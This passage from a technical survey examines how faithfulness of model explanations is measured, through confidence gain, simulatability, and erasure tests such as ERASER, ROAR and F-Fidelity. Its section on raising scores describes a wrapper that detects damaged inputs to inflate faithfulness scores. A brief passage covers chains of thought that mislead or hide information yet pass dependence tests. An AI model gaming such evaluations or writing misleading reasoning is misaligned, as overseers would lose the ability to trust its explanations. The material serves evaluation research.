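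The longer sentence about the marker is both useful and faithful when the patient has pneumonia. When the patient does not, the sentence is just as faithful, since the classifier did the same thing, but its score is negative because the predicted class is not the true one. If the classifier is right for 80 percent of Hospital A's patients, the sentence's average gain is 0.8 × 0.08 − 0.2 × 0.08, or about 0.05. If the classifier is right for half of them, the average is zero. The sentence's average score therefore rises with the classifier's accuracy, even though its faithfulness stays the same.

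A researcher who chose explanations by confidence gain would choose the hazy patch and might conclude that the classifier relies on the lungs. That mistake would matter at Hospital B, where the classifier gives a patient with the same hazy patch a probability of only 0.10.

### Scoring the predicted class instead

One remedy is to replace the true class with the class the explained model predicted:

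gain for the predicted class = p(predicted class | input, explanation) − p(predicted class | input)

Jacovi and Goldberg recommend keeping gold labels out of faithfulness tests. People need explanations of a model's wrong predictions as much as of its right ones, and gold labels introduce human ideas of what the model should have done. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) likewise uses the probability of the predicted class.

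In the X-ray example, scoring the predicted class instead of the true class means that the score no longer depends on whether the patient has pneumonia. The longer sentence about the marker now scores +0.08 for both patients. The change also no longer rewards explanations that contradict the prediction, such as the sentence about race tracks when a classifier has answered "neutral". Suppose the sentence "There is no hazy patch in the lungs" lowers the probability of pneumonia from 0.80 to 0.45. For the patient without pneumonia, its gain is +0.35 for the true class but −0.35 for the predicted class. Hase and colleagues designed their leakage-adjusted simulatability score around the model's output for this reason.

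The other two failures remain because they occur when the prediction is right, so the predicted and correct classes are the same. The hazy patch still scores +0.15, and the bare report of the marker still scores zero.

Scoring the predicted class can also reward false explanations. Suppose someone appends "There is a hazy patch in the right lung" to the X-ray of the patient without pneumonia. The sentence is both false and unfaithful. It lowers the probability of the true class by 0.15, so the original score penalises it. The new score is +0.15, because the sentence raises the probability of the wrong class that the classifier predicted. The test in *FaithLM* also compares the model's output with its own earlier output, and it would rate this explanation as faithful, because adding the opposite statement, that there is no hazy patch, reverses the prediction.

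Choosing which class to score also leaves open how to measure faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* points out that existing measures for highlights and word-importance scores can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so the choice of measure partly determines which explanation a researcher calls more faithful. Still, the predicted class is the right target for a question about the model, while the true class suits the question of whether an explanation helps a reader get the answer right.

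### Explanations written before the answer

The X-ray classifier had made its prediction before anyone added text, whereas a chain of thought comes before the model's answer. If the chain of thought raises the model's confidence, it does so in the run that the researcher wants to explain. This is a strong reply to the objections above, and it relies on a distinction that Siegel and colleagues draw between two kinds of faithfulness.

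Explanatory faithfulness is faithfulness in the sense used so far, and any explanation can have it. Causal faithfulness also requires that the prediction depend on the written reasoning, so it is possible only when the reasoning comes before the prediction.

A researcher can test whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought by changing or removing the text. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) describes tests that record how much the score of the top predicted class changes. One test cuts off a third of the reasoning. Removing all of it would give the size of the gain for the predicted class, but not its sign, which these tests ignore. That makes sense here, because reasoning that made the model less confident still influenced it. In another test, which paraphrases the reasoning, a large change counts against the explanation, because different wording should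 not matter if the answer depends on the meaning of the text.

An explanation can be misleading even when the classifier's answer depends on it. Suppose the X-ray classifier now writes a sentence before it answers, and writes "There is a hazy patch in the right lung" whenever it detects Hospital A's marker, even when the lungs are clear. Writing the sentence raises the probability it gives pneumonia from 0.80 to 0.95. Because the sentence caused this increase, it passes a test of causal dependence. But the marker prompted the sentence, and anyone who relied on the sentence would believe that the classifier had examined the lungs. Siegel and colleagues point out that, in general, dependence does not guarantee informative text. A model might come to use words in ways that people do not, or hide information in its phrasing.

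Low dependence is just as hard to interpret. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, criticise tests that plant a mistake in a chain of thought and count the model as unfaithful if it ignores the mistake. Such tests are valid only if the model needs the chain. When the chain hardly improves accuracy, the model may be answering from the question alone, and the result does not show whether the original chain described its reasoning. Siegel and colleagues expect this to become more common as models learn to solve more tasks without written steps.

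The reply therefore applies to text that a model writes before answering, scored by its effect on the answer the model actually gave. In that case, a change in confidence is evidence that the text influenced the answer. The reply does not apply to explanations written afterwards or by people, or to gains in a separate reader's confidence.

Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires changing the input. Siegel and colleagues inserted single words and checked whether the model's new explanation mentioned them. One premise described three people in a carriage pulled by four horses, and the hypothesis said the horses were scrawny. The model gave "neutral" a probability of 75 percent. After the researchers inserted "joyous" before "horses", it gave "contradiction" 94.4 percent and explained that the horses were joyous, so they were not scrawny. The inference is odd, but the explanation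 correctly includes the word that changed the prediction. In an example from the follow-up paper, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), inserting "grayish" changed the prediction substantially, but the explanation did not mention the word.

An explanation that copied out the whole input would pass a test that checked only for missing words. Siegel and colleagues therefore compute the correlation between how much each inserted word shifts the model's probabilities and whether the explanation mentions it. To score well, explanations have to leave out the words that made little difference. An explanation of the X-ray that listed the marker along with every visible feature of the lungs would score poorly.

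Parcalabescu and Frank object that tests of this kind compare only a model's outputs. They say such tests measure self-consistency, which they consider necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because the parts of a model that produce its answers may not even overlap with those that produce its explanations. Siegel and colleagues answer that if changing part of the input changes the output, the model's reasoning depends on that part. This seems right, but it justifies conclusions only about what mattered to a prediction, not about the steps between input and output. When an explanation is added after the prediction, the confidence gain does not show even what mattered, because adding a sentence to the X-ray does not reveal what in the image the classifier had used.

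### Explanations that help an observer predict the model

The other strong reply, based on simulatability, is that an explanation must carry some information about a model if it consistently helps an observer predict what the model will do. Mayne and colleagues turn this into the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) identifies the underlying assumption that a faithful explanation lets someone reproduce the model's decision process. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) finds a similar assumption in the score from Hase and colleagues, which treats explanations as faithful if they make the model easier to simulate.

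The principle works well on the X-ray classifier. Suppose an observer sees the image with the hazy patch and Hospital A's marker, learns that the classifier predicted pneumonia, and has to predict its answer for the same image with Hospital B's marker. The classifier would answer "no pneumonia". Without an explanation, the observer would probably expect the answer to stay the same, since the lungs have not changed, and might give "no pneumonia" a probability of 0.20. Reading about the marker might raise this to 0.90, and reading about the hazy patch might lower it to 0.10. These numbers are also invented, and only their order matters. The explanation that cites the marker scores 0.70 and the one that cites the hazy patch scores -0.10, which reverses their order under the confidence gain.

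It matters that the observer predicts the model's answer to a different input. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they could trust the model only when the highlights looked sensible, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Such highlights could also defeat a simulatability test that uses only the original input. On a yes-or-no question, an observer who knows the right answer and has learned that highlighted punctuation marks an error can work out that the model gave the wrong answer. But the highlights would not help the observer predict how the model's answer changes when the input does.

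The choice of related inputs then determines how much the test can reveal. Mayne and colleagues used real records that differed from the original in at most two features, because artificially edited records can describe medically implausible patients. They also wanted to avoid inputs too different from the original. In an example they cite, a model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea compares the two weights, and the observer must predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. That answer depends mostly on the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight, which the explanation doesn't give.

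The drawback of realistic inputs is that they preserve the correlations in the data. If most of Hospital A's X-rays show a hazy patch and most of Hospital B's do not, an observer who believes that the classifier looks for haze will predict most of its answers correctly. Only X-rays that break the correlation between the haze and the marker can reveal the error. Jacovi and Goldberg trace tests of this kind to the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Correlated features are a problem for that assumption. In the Mount Sinai data that Zech and colleagues used, 31,838 of the 39,574 X-rays with the relevant label came from portable scanners. A classifier that detected portable scanners and one that detected the hospital could give the same answer on many images for different reasons.

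The result also depends on the observer. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), training a model to explain itself produced explanations that helped weak observers and misled strong ones. A plausible explanation might help an observer by adding context even if it comes from an unrelated source, so Mayne and colleagues compare a model's explanations with ones other models wrote for the same answers.

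Researchers disagree about what to call the property these tests measure. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* describes simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the observer is a person or a language model, but uses it to measure how useful explanations are. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes an explanation that improves predictions as "useful for simulation". The second description fits the evidence better because an explanation can improve predictions by citing something that only accompanies the real cause.

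This reply applies to scores based on how well a reader predicts the explained model's output, and it is most convincing when the reader must predict the output for a changed input. It gives little support to the confidence gain, which is based on the reader's confidence in the true class of the original input. When the explained model is right, its output is the true class, so the score doesn't show whether the reader has learned about the patient or about the classifier. When the model is wrong, a reader loses credit for correctly predicting its output.

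## Tests that delete parts of the input

In an erasure test, a researcher deletes a highlight from the input, or keeps only the highlight, and measures how much the explained model's confidence falls. These tests normally use the model's confidence in the predicted class, so they also work on unlabeled inputs.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The standard formulas are those of ERASER, the benchmark in which DeYoung and colleagues brought together seven text datasets with human-marked highlights:

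comprehensiveness = p(predicted class | input) − p(predicted class | input without the highlight)

sufficiency = p(predicted class | input) − p(predicted class | highlight alone)

A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, because deleting it removes the model's evidence. It has low sufficiency, because deleting the rest of the input barely lowers the model's confidence. Treating a lower sufficiency score as better is confusing, and some later papers reverse the sign.

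Suppose a classifier predicts contradiction for the race-dog pair because the hypothesis contains "yard". It gives contradiction a probability of 0.70 for the whole pair, 0.30 with "yard" deleted, and 0.65 for "yard" alone. The highlight "yard" has a comprehensiveness of 0.40 and a sufficiency of 0.05. If deleting "track" leaves the probability at 0.70 and "track" alone gives 0.30, the highlight "track" has a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 0.40. Both scores favour "yard", the word the classifier used, over "track", the more plausible one.

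The two scores can disagree when an input contains the same evidence twice. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, give the example of an abusive Wikipedia comment with two insults, only one of which the annotator had marked. Given only the marked insult, the classifier remained fully confident, but deleting that insult lowered the probability by only 0.001 because the other one was still there. Low comprehensiveness therefore does not prove that a model did not use the highlighted text.

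Many methods give every word an importance score, so someone has to decide how many of the top words count as the highlight. DeYoung and colleagues sometimes use the average length of the human highlights in a dataset. Their other solution is to average over several sizes, namely the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens:

average comprehensiveness = 1/(B + 1) × Σ [ p(predicted class | input) − p(predicted class | input without r_k) ]

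The sum runs from k = 0 to B, where B is the number of sizes (here five) and r_k is the highlight of the kth size. The highlight r_0 is empty, so its term is zero. Average sufficiency works the same way, but the classifier receives only r_k instead of the input with r_k removed.

The table gives these averages for two of the datasets. In FEVER, the task is to decide whether a passage supports or refutes a claim. Attention scores are the weights a network uses to combine words, and gradient scores measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each word's representation. LIME, the method from *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model to the classifier's predictions on many edited copies of the input.

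| Source of the scores | FEVER, comprehensiveness | FEVER, sufficiency | e-SNLI, comprehensiveness | e-SNLI, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradients | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random order | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

The last row matters most. On FEVER, attention does about as well as putting the words in random order, and on e-SNLI its sufficiency is worse than random. LIME does best, but it has an advantage. It finds important words by editing the input and recording how the model's output changes, which is very close to what the test measures.

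### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two image tests that cover every highlight size at once. Both use an importance map, which gives each pixel a score. In the deletion test, the researcher sets the most important pixels to zero, a few at a time, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step until the image is blank. The test score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels deleted. With a good map, the probability drops sharply early on, so a smaller area is better. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in order of importance, so a larger area is better.

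The deletion curve holds much the same information as average comprehensiveness, which is the starting probability minus the average probability that remains. But the area under the curve does not account for the starting probability, so a classifier that was unsure to begin with tends to get a small area whatever the map looks like.

Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on human judgement, because people could penalise a map for correctly showing that a classifier had recognised a car from the road beneath it. On the image classifier ResNet50, their own method, RISE, had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727, compared with 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME. RISE builds its maps by masking random parts of the image and giving more weight to the masks that leave the probability high, so like LIME it has an advantage on tests of this kind.

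They also had to decide what to put in place of a missing pixel. Adding an oval region of the image to a plain background can make a classifier predict "balloon", because the edge of the region looks like an object. For insertion, they therefore started from a blurred image, which avoids sharp edges. For deletion, they replaced pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

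### Inputs the model never learned to handle

The best-known objection to erasure tests is that deletion creates inputs unlike anything in the training data, as in the balloon example. The model's confidence may then fall because the input is strange, even if the model has lost little information.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value, a ResNet-50 network's accuracy fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. New networks trained on images with the same proportion of pixels replaced reached 63.53 percent, a fall of about 13 points instead of 76.

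Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept the worry but reject the usual reasoning behind it. They argue that, for a particular trained model, replacing part of the input clearly caused the fall. The problem is how people interpret the result. People expect a highlight to reflect what the model learned from data, but on inputs the model never learned to handle, its output depends heavily on chance factors such as its random initial weights.

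One example is a model that classifies the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a mask token and subtracts the label's new probability from its old one. Every word becomes the same masked input, and the training data includes no examples of how to classify it. The model's output for it is therefore arbitrary, yet every importance score depends on that output.

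How a word is deleted also matters. Hase and colleagues compared five methods: cutting the word out, replacing it with the mask token, setting its internal representation to zero, hiding it from the network's attention, and averaging over likely replacements. They applied each method to the same randomly chosen words and measured accuracy. With the model BERT on short film reviews, zeroing lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the mask token did. Any highlight's score would therefore depend partly on the deletion method, which papers often treat as a technical detail.

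### Training on damaged inputs, and gentler damage

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose training the classifier on damaged inputs from the start. Each training batch includes a second copy of every example in it, with most of the copy's words deleted at random. This lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. It raised accuracy on damaged inputs by as much as 22.9 points, and the choice of deletion method then made almost no difference.

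Training models on damaged inputs also changed how some explanation methods ranked. Anchors, for example, searches for words that almost always produce the same prediction. On SNLI, the dataset behind e-SNLI, keeping only the highlight lowered ordinary models' probability by an average of 11.9 points for Anchors and 20.0 for LIME, so Anchors looked better. With models trained on damaged inputs, the drops were 31.0 and 27.1, so LIME looked better. A search procedure that looks directly for the highlight with the best score ranked first among all eight methods with both kinds of model.

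Training this way is a sound solution for someone about to build a classifier, but it does not help with one already in use, because retraining it produces a different model.

In RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), a test by Hooker and colleagues, the researcher computes an importance map for every image in the training and test sets, replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of pixels with the average colour, and trains new networks from scratch on the result. The more accuracy falls, the better the maps are judged to be. To check the procedure, Hooker and colleagues made artificial data with 16 features, of which only 4 carried information, and ranked the features in exactly the wrong order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until the 12 uninformative features, 75 percent of the total, were gone and the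 informative ones began to be removed.

On real photographs, three widely used methods did no better than random maps and often worse. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random.

ROAR gives one score to a whole set of explanations, based on accuracy for the true class, so it cannot assess the highlight for a single prediction. The retrained network may also learn to use other evidence. Suppose faithful highlights for the X-ray classifier pick out the hospital's marker. A network retrained on images without markers might learn to use the lungs instead and be nearly as accurate, so ROAR would give the faithful highlights a poor score. Hooker and colleagues recognise this problem with redundant evidence and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy as more pixels are removed.

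*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. For example, if a highlight covers a dog exactly, deleting the highlighted pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another bias, in favour of blurry maps.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, avoid the informative holes by choosing the training damage without reference to any explanation. They fine-tune one copy of the classifier on inputs with random parts masked, and use that copy to test every method. They also limit how much the test deletes. From a highlight of s elements in an input of n elements, they delete a random fraction equal to

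min( α, βn/s )

where α is the fraction they would like to delete and β is the largest share of the whole input that may go missing. With 1,000 image patches, a highlight of 400, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the fraction is 0.25. The test therefore deletes 100 highlighted patches, a tenth of the image, and the fine-tuned copy has practised on damage of that size. Like ROAR, F-Fidelity departs from the usual practice of tracking the predicted class, because it counts how often the model gives the true one.

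To compare tests, Zheng and colleagues replaced growing proportions of an existing method's maps with noise, so that they knew which maps should rank higher. They then measured how well each test recovered that order when it deleted the most important pixels, on a scale from −1 (perfect) to +1 (exactly backwards). With SmoothGrad-Squared maps on CIFAR-100, a set of small images, ROAR scored −0.66 and F-Fidelity −1.00. With maps from another method, Grad-CAM, ROAR scored +0.99 and F-Fidelity −0.60. An earlier version of F-Fidelity without the fine-tuning scored +0.20 on the Grad-CAM maps, which suggests that the fine-tuning matters.

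This is a clever check, but it assumes that the original maps were faithful enough for noise to make them worse. F-Fidelity still measures a fine-tuned copy of the classifier, which may rely on different evidence than the original does.

Soft erasure leaves the classifier unchanged and damages the input less than deleting whole words does. The researcher randomly zeroes some of the numbers that represent each word inside the model, zeroing more of them for words with high importance scores to measure comprehensiveness, and more for words with low scores to measure sufficiency. This uses the full range of importance scores, so it doesn't need a cutoff between highlighted words and the rest. Light erasure resembles dropout, a common training technique that zeroes a small share of a network's internal numbers. Heavy erasure is still unlike anything in the model's training, and the losses that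 Hase and colleagues found when they zeroed whole words suggest that it can do a lot of damage.

### What the model predicts from nothing

Even when an input looks familiar to the model, the score can mislead, because a model can be confident with no evidence. Carton and colleagues trained a classifier to detect personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, and it answered "no attack" even when the input was empty. In one harmless comment, "makes sense . have a good one .", the annotator rightly marked nothing. This empty highlight had almost perfect sufficiency, since removing the entire comment lowered the probability of "no attack" by only 0.029.

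They correct for this with the null difference, N, the most that a highlight could reasonably account for:

N = p(predicted class | input) − p(predicted class | empty input)

Written with ERASER's definitions, their normalised scores are

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / N

normalised sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / N

with both limited to the range from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. Suppose a model gives its predicted class 0.95 for the full input, 0.90 for an empty one and 0.91 for the highlight alone. The sufficiency of 0.04 looks excellent. But N is only 0.05, so the normalised score is 0.2, and the highlight has recovered a fifth of the little there was to explain. When N is close to zero, tiny changes in probability cause large swings in the normalised scores, so it makes sense to report N alongside them.

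On FEVER, human highlights had seemed more comprehensive for refuted claims than for supported ones. Normalisation nearly closed this gap, which suggests that it came from the model's bias towards one answer. A similar gap on film reviews remained, and scores still depended on the model. Before normalisation, human highlights had lower sufficiency with RoBERTa, the most accurate model in the study, than with the much simpler logistic regression or random forests on five of six datasets. The highlights were the same for every model, so a difference in scores between two models is weak evidence of whose explanations are better. Even a single model's normalised scores kept changing during training after its accuracy had settled.

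Carton and colleagues also removed growing random portions of a highlight and recomputed sufficiency and comprehensiveness each time. If a highlight is full of irrelevant words, both scores should fall slowly. If its words repeat the same evidence, sufficiency should fall slowly but comprehensiveness quickly, because any word removed from the highlight can support the prediction by itself. If the words work only in combination, sufficiency should fall quickly and comprehensiveness slowly. Film reviews fitted the pattern for repeated evidence, and e-SNLI fitted the pattern for words that work only in combination.

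### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that a classifier's scores can improve greatly while its predictions and highlights barely change. They exploited the fact that an input without its highlight and a highlight on its own both look different from normal text.

They wrapped an existing classifier in a second model, a detector, trained to recognise three kinds of input:

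- For a complete text, the wrapper passes on the original classifier's answer.
- For a highlight alone, it gives the class that the highlight supports a probability of 1.
- For a text without its highlight, it gives that class a probability of 0.

Each method's highlights were its top 10 percent of tokens. The table gives comprehensiveness before and after wrapping on two ERASER datasets, film reviews and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages). Integrated gradients refines the gradient method.

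| Source of the highlights | Reviews, before | Reviews, after | BoolQ, before | BoolQ, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 92.4 on the reviews and 58.4 on BoolQ. The detector recognised an average of 99 percent of complete texts across all the datasets and methods, so users would have noticed almost no difference. Random highlights with the wrapper scored far higher than LIME's highlights without it.

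Hsia and colleagues define sufficiency with the opposite sign from ERASER, so that higher is better. When they add it to comprehensiveness, the probability for the full input cancels, leaving the probability for the highlight alone minus the probability for the text without the highlight. Wrapping raised the average sum, which cannot exceed 1, from 0.14 to 0.78 on the reviews and from 0.05 to 0.88 on BoolQ.

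The scores are correct for damaged texts, where the wrapped system really does depend on the highlight. But an erasure test observes a model on damaged inputs, and the researcher has to assume that the model treats complete inputs the same way. The wrapper is designed to break that assumption. An honest developer is unlikely to build one, but training a model to do well on these scores could unintentionally push it in the same direction. As Hsia and colleagues acknowledge, the trick would fail if the damaged inputs looked natural enough for the detector to miss them.

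Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a test that gives the highlights to a separate evaluator trained on randomly masked texts. EVAL-X should expose highlights that merely signal the predicted class, because the evaluator's accuracy on them should drop by more than 10 percent. Hsia and colleagues took the classifier's answer and highlighted the words in the text that were most typical of that class in the training data, without checking which words the classifier had used. With ten words highlighted, the evaluator's accuracy was already 83.7 percent, close enough to the classifier's 92.5 percent to pass. Training the evaluator on masked texts may make the test inputs less unfamiliar to it, but it does not stop highlights from signalling the predicted class.

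### Comparing each highlight with random ones

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, combine several of these lessons. They compare each highlight with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens from the same text, and they edit the input in more than one way. Their main score is a normalised form of sufficiency:

retention = [ p(highlight kept) − p(empty input) ] / [ p(full input) − p(empty input) ]

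The win rate is the share of random sets that the highlight beats on this score. In their illustration, a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.78 for "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" and 0.50 for an empty input. The highlight is "gorgeous" and "seductive". If the researcher deletes every other word, the probability is 0.72, so the retention is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. The highlight beats 46 of the 50 random sets, a win rate of 92 percent. The other editing method, retrieval infill, replaces the words outside the highlight with words from other texts in the dataset, excluding those that indicate a label. This gives a probability of 0.61, a retention of 0.39 and a win rate of 68 percent.

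The main experiment covered seven language models on four English datasets. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each highlight consisted of the 20 percent of tokens with the highest attention or gradient scores. This gives 28 combinations of model and dataset for each kind of score, which the table sorts by average win rate when the researchers deleted the tokens outside the highlight. A random highlight would win about half the time.

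| Source of the highlights | Above 60 percent | 50 to 60 percent | Below 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Gradients | 7 | 7 | 14 |

Highlights beat chance in 38 of the 56 combinations, but by a comfortable margin in only 23. Gradient highlights beat chance in exactly half of their combinations, the rate expected from a method that does not work, although a few of their wins were very large. With Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI, for example, they beat 97.2 percent of the random sets. In one failure, the gradient method highlighted the word "a" and none of the adjectives in a glowing film review.

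Basu and Chakraborty call the 18 results below 50 percent "anti-faithful", meaning worse than random. That label is too strong for nine of them, which lie within five points of 50, because the margins of error they report for results in the middle of the range are about that wide. The other nine are further below 50, so they are harder to attribute to chance.

Switching from deletion to infill moved 5 of the 28 attention results across the 55 percent threshold that Basu and Chakraborty require for positive evidence. The largest change was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where the win rate for attention fell from 86.4 to 42.6 percent. The gradient win rate for the same model and dataset only fell from 83.7 to 83.4 percent, so attention looked better under deletion but worse under infill. On long film reviews, switching to infill usually had the opposite effect, perhaps because deleting four-fifths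 of a long text leaves something very unlike a review. However, the words borrowed for infill can carry competing evidence. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting at least two kinds of edit and treating any gap between them as uncertainty about the result.

Basu and Chakraborty also applied both approaches to chains of thought from ten larger models, deleting or keeping whole reasoning steps instead of tokens. They counted ERASER-style scores above 0.5 and win rates above 55 percent as passes. The verdicts differed in 53 of 120 comparisons, and in 49 of those only the ERASER-style score passed. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on commonsense questions, comprehensiveness was 0.95, close to the maximum, but the win rate was 19 percent. Removing the supposedly important steps did great harm, but removing random ones usually did more. Basu and Chakraborty chose the 0.5 cutoff themselves.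 DeYoung and colleagues had printed results for random orderings next to their own from the start, and it is a mistake to read a raw score without that comparison.

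## Adding an explanation compared with deleting it

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency remove text from an input, while the confidence gain adds text to it. A classifier simple enough to compute by hand allows a direct comparison when it serves as both the explained model and the reader.

### A classifier that counts words

The classifier labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Each word has a fixed weight, and the classifier adds up the weights of all the words in the sentence, counting a repeated word each time it occurs. The log-odds of "positive" are this total plus a constant b, called the bias. Here b is 0, the weights are +1.5 for "wonderful", +1.0 for "Spielberg" and +2.0 for "award-winning", and every other word has a weight of 0.

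These weights are fictional, but the method, logistic regression on word counts, is standard. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained such a classifier on real film reviews. It gave "Spielberg" a strongly positive weight because many of Steven Spielberg's films get good reviews, although the name expresses no opinion. The surname of Steven Seagal, a martial-arts actor, counted more heavily against a film than the word "failure".

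The input is "Spielberg directs a wonderful cast", the true class is positive, and the highlight is "wonderful".

| What the classifier receives | Log-odds | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| The full sentence | 2.5 | 0.924 |
| The sentence without "wonderful" | 1.0 | 0.731 |
| "wonderful" alone | 1.5 | 0.818 |
| The sentence with "wonderful" appended | 4.0 | 0.982 |

Computed from unrounded probabilities, comprehensiveness is 0.193, sufficiency is 0.107 and confidence gain is 0.058. Deleting the word therefore changes the probability more than three times as much as appending it does.

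### Equal shifts in log-odds, unequal shifts in probability

On the log-odds scale the difference disappears. Let L be the log-odds for the full input and W the total weight of the highlight. Deleting the highlight leaves L − W, and appending a second copy gives L + W, so

L − (L − W) = W = (L + W) − L

For "wonderful", both shifts are 1.5. The proof does not depend on the weights, so it holds for any additive model, one whose log-odds are a sum of separate contributions from the words. Sufficiency in log-odds is L − (b + W), the total weight of the words outside the highlight, which here is the 1.0 from "Spielberg".

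The probabilities differ because the curve that converts log-odds to probabilities saturates, flattening near 0 and 1. Its slope at probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.197 at 0.731, 0.070 at 0.924 and 0.018 at 0.982. Appending "wonderful" moves the classifier further along the flat part of the curve, so it changes the probability less than deleting the word, which moves the classifier back down the steep part.

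The size of the difference has an exact formula. With t = tanh(L/2) and s = tanh(W/2),

comprehensiveness − gain = t s² (1 − t²) / (1 − t² s²)

Every factor except t is positive when W is not zero, so the difference has the same sign as L. In a two-class model, the predicted class has positive log-odds. When the prediction is correct, deleting a highlight that supports it therefore lowers the probability more than appending the highlight raises it.

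Saturation also changes the scores of a single word from one sentence to the next.

| Sentence | Log-odds | Comprehensiveness of "wonderful" | Gain from appending "wonderful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A wonderful cast" | 1.5 | 0.318 | 0.135 |
| "Spielberg directs a wonderful cast" | 2.5 | 0.193 | 0.058 |
| "Spielberg directs a wonderful, award-winning cast" | 4.5 | 0.036 | 0.009 |

The word has the same weight throughout, so comparing either score across inputs partly compares the classifier's initial confidence. Within one correctly classified input, however, all three scores rank highlights in the same order, because each then depends only on W. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves a similar result for importance scores in a linear model, where the methods that do best on the deletion test also do best on the insertion test.

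Neural networks are not additive in general, but treating them as additive can be a good approximation. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) deleted random sets of sentences from documents that a language model had used to write a response, and recorded the probability of the original response each time. They then fitted a sum, with one weight per sentence, to the log-odds rather than the probability, because a sum can go below 0 or above 1 and a probability cannot. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 altered versions of a 98-sentence document were enough for an accurate fit. Deleting the two most important sentences together had an effect close to the sum of the effects of deleting each alone.

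This is evidence about deletion only. A model can be additive over the sentences it has and still give the same output when one of them is repeated. If the review classifier recorded only whether a word was present, appending "wonderful" would leave the probability at 0.924, a gain of zero, while the comprehensiveness would still be 0.193. The equal shifts in log-odds therefore depend on the model counting the same evidence twice.

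### Text that was never in the input

Suppose the explanation is "award-winning", a word that does not occur in the sentence. Appending it raises the log-odds to 4.5 and the probability to 0.989, a gain of 0.065. That is more than the 0.058 for "wonderful", although the classifier cannot have used "award-winning" because it was not in the input. If the classifier recorded only the presence of words, "award-winning" would still score 0.065, while "wonderful", the word behind the prediction, would score zero because it is already in the sentence.

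Deletion tests can't score "award-winning" because it isn't in the original text. A researcher could still run the classifier on "award-winning" alone, which gives a probability of 0.881. That is closer to the original 0.924 than the 0.818 for "wonderful" alone, so a sufficiency score extended to new text would also rank the wrong word higher.

The confidence gain is a deletion score for a different input, the text with the explanation attached. Deleting the explanation from that text lowers the true class's probability by exactly the gain, for every model and every explanation. A positive gain therefore shows only that the model responded to the explanation when it was attached.

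Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that caused a model's statement from sources that support it. If a model misreads a fact in a document and writes something false, the document may not support the statement at all, but deleting the misread fact should make the statement less likely. Deletion tests are meant to find causes of this kind. Appending text doesn't directly test either relation. The appended "award-winning" did not cause the original prediction, and text can change a model's confidence in a label without being good support for it.

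Even a highlight is ambiguous. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, it can mean that the prediction depends on the highlighted words or that those words are enough to support it. Comprehensiveness tests the first meaning and sufficiency tests the second. The paper puts eight tests of highlights and importance scores into a common form, and none of them appends the explanation to a complete input.

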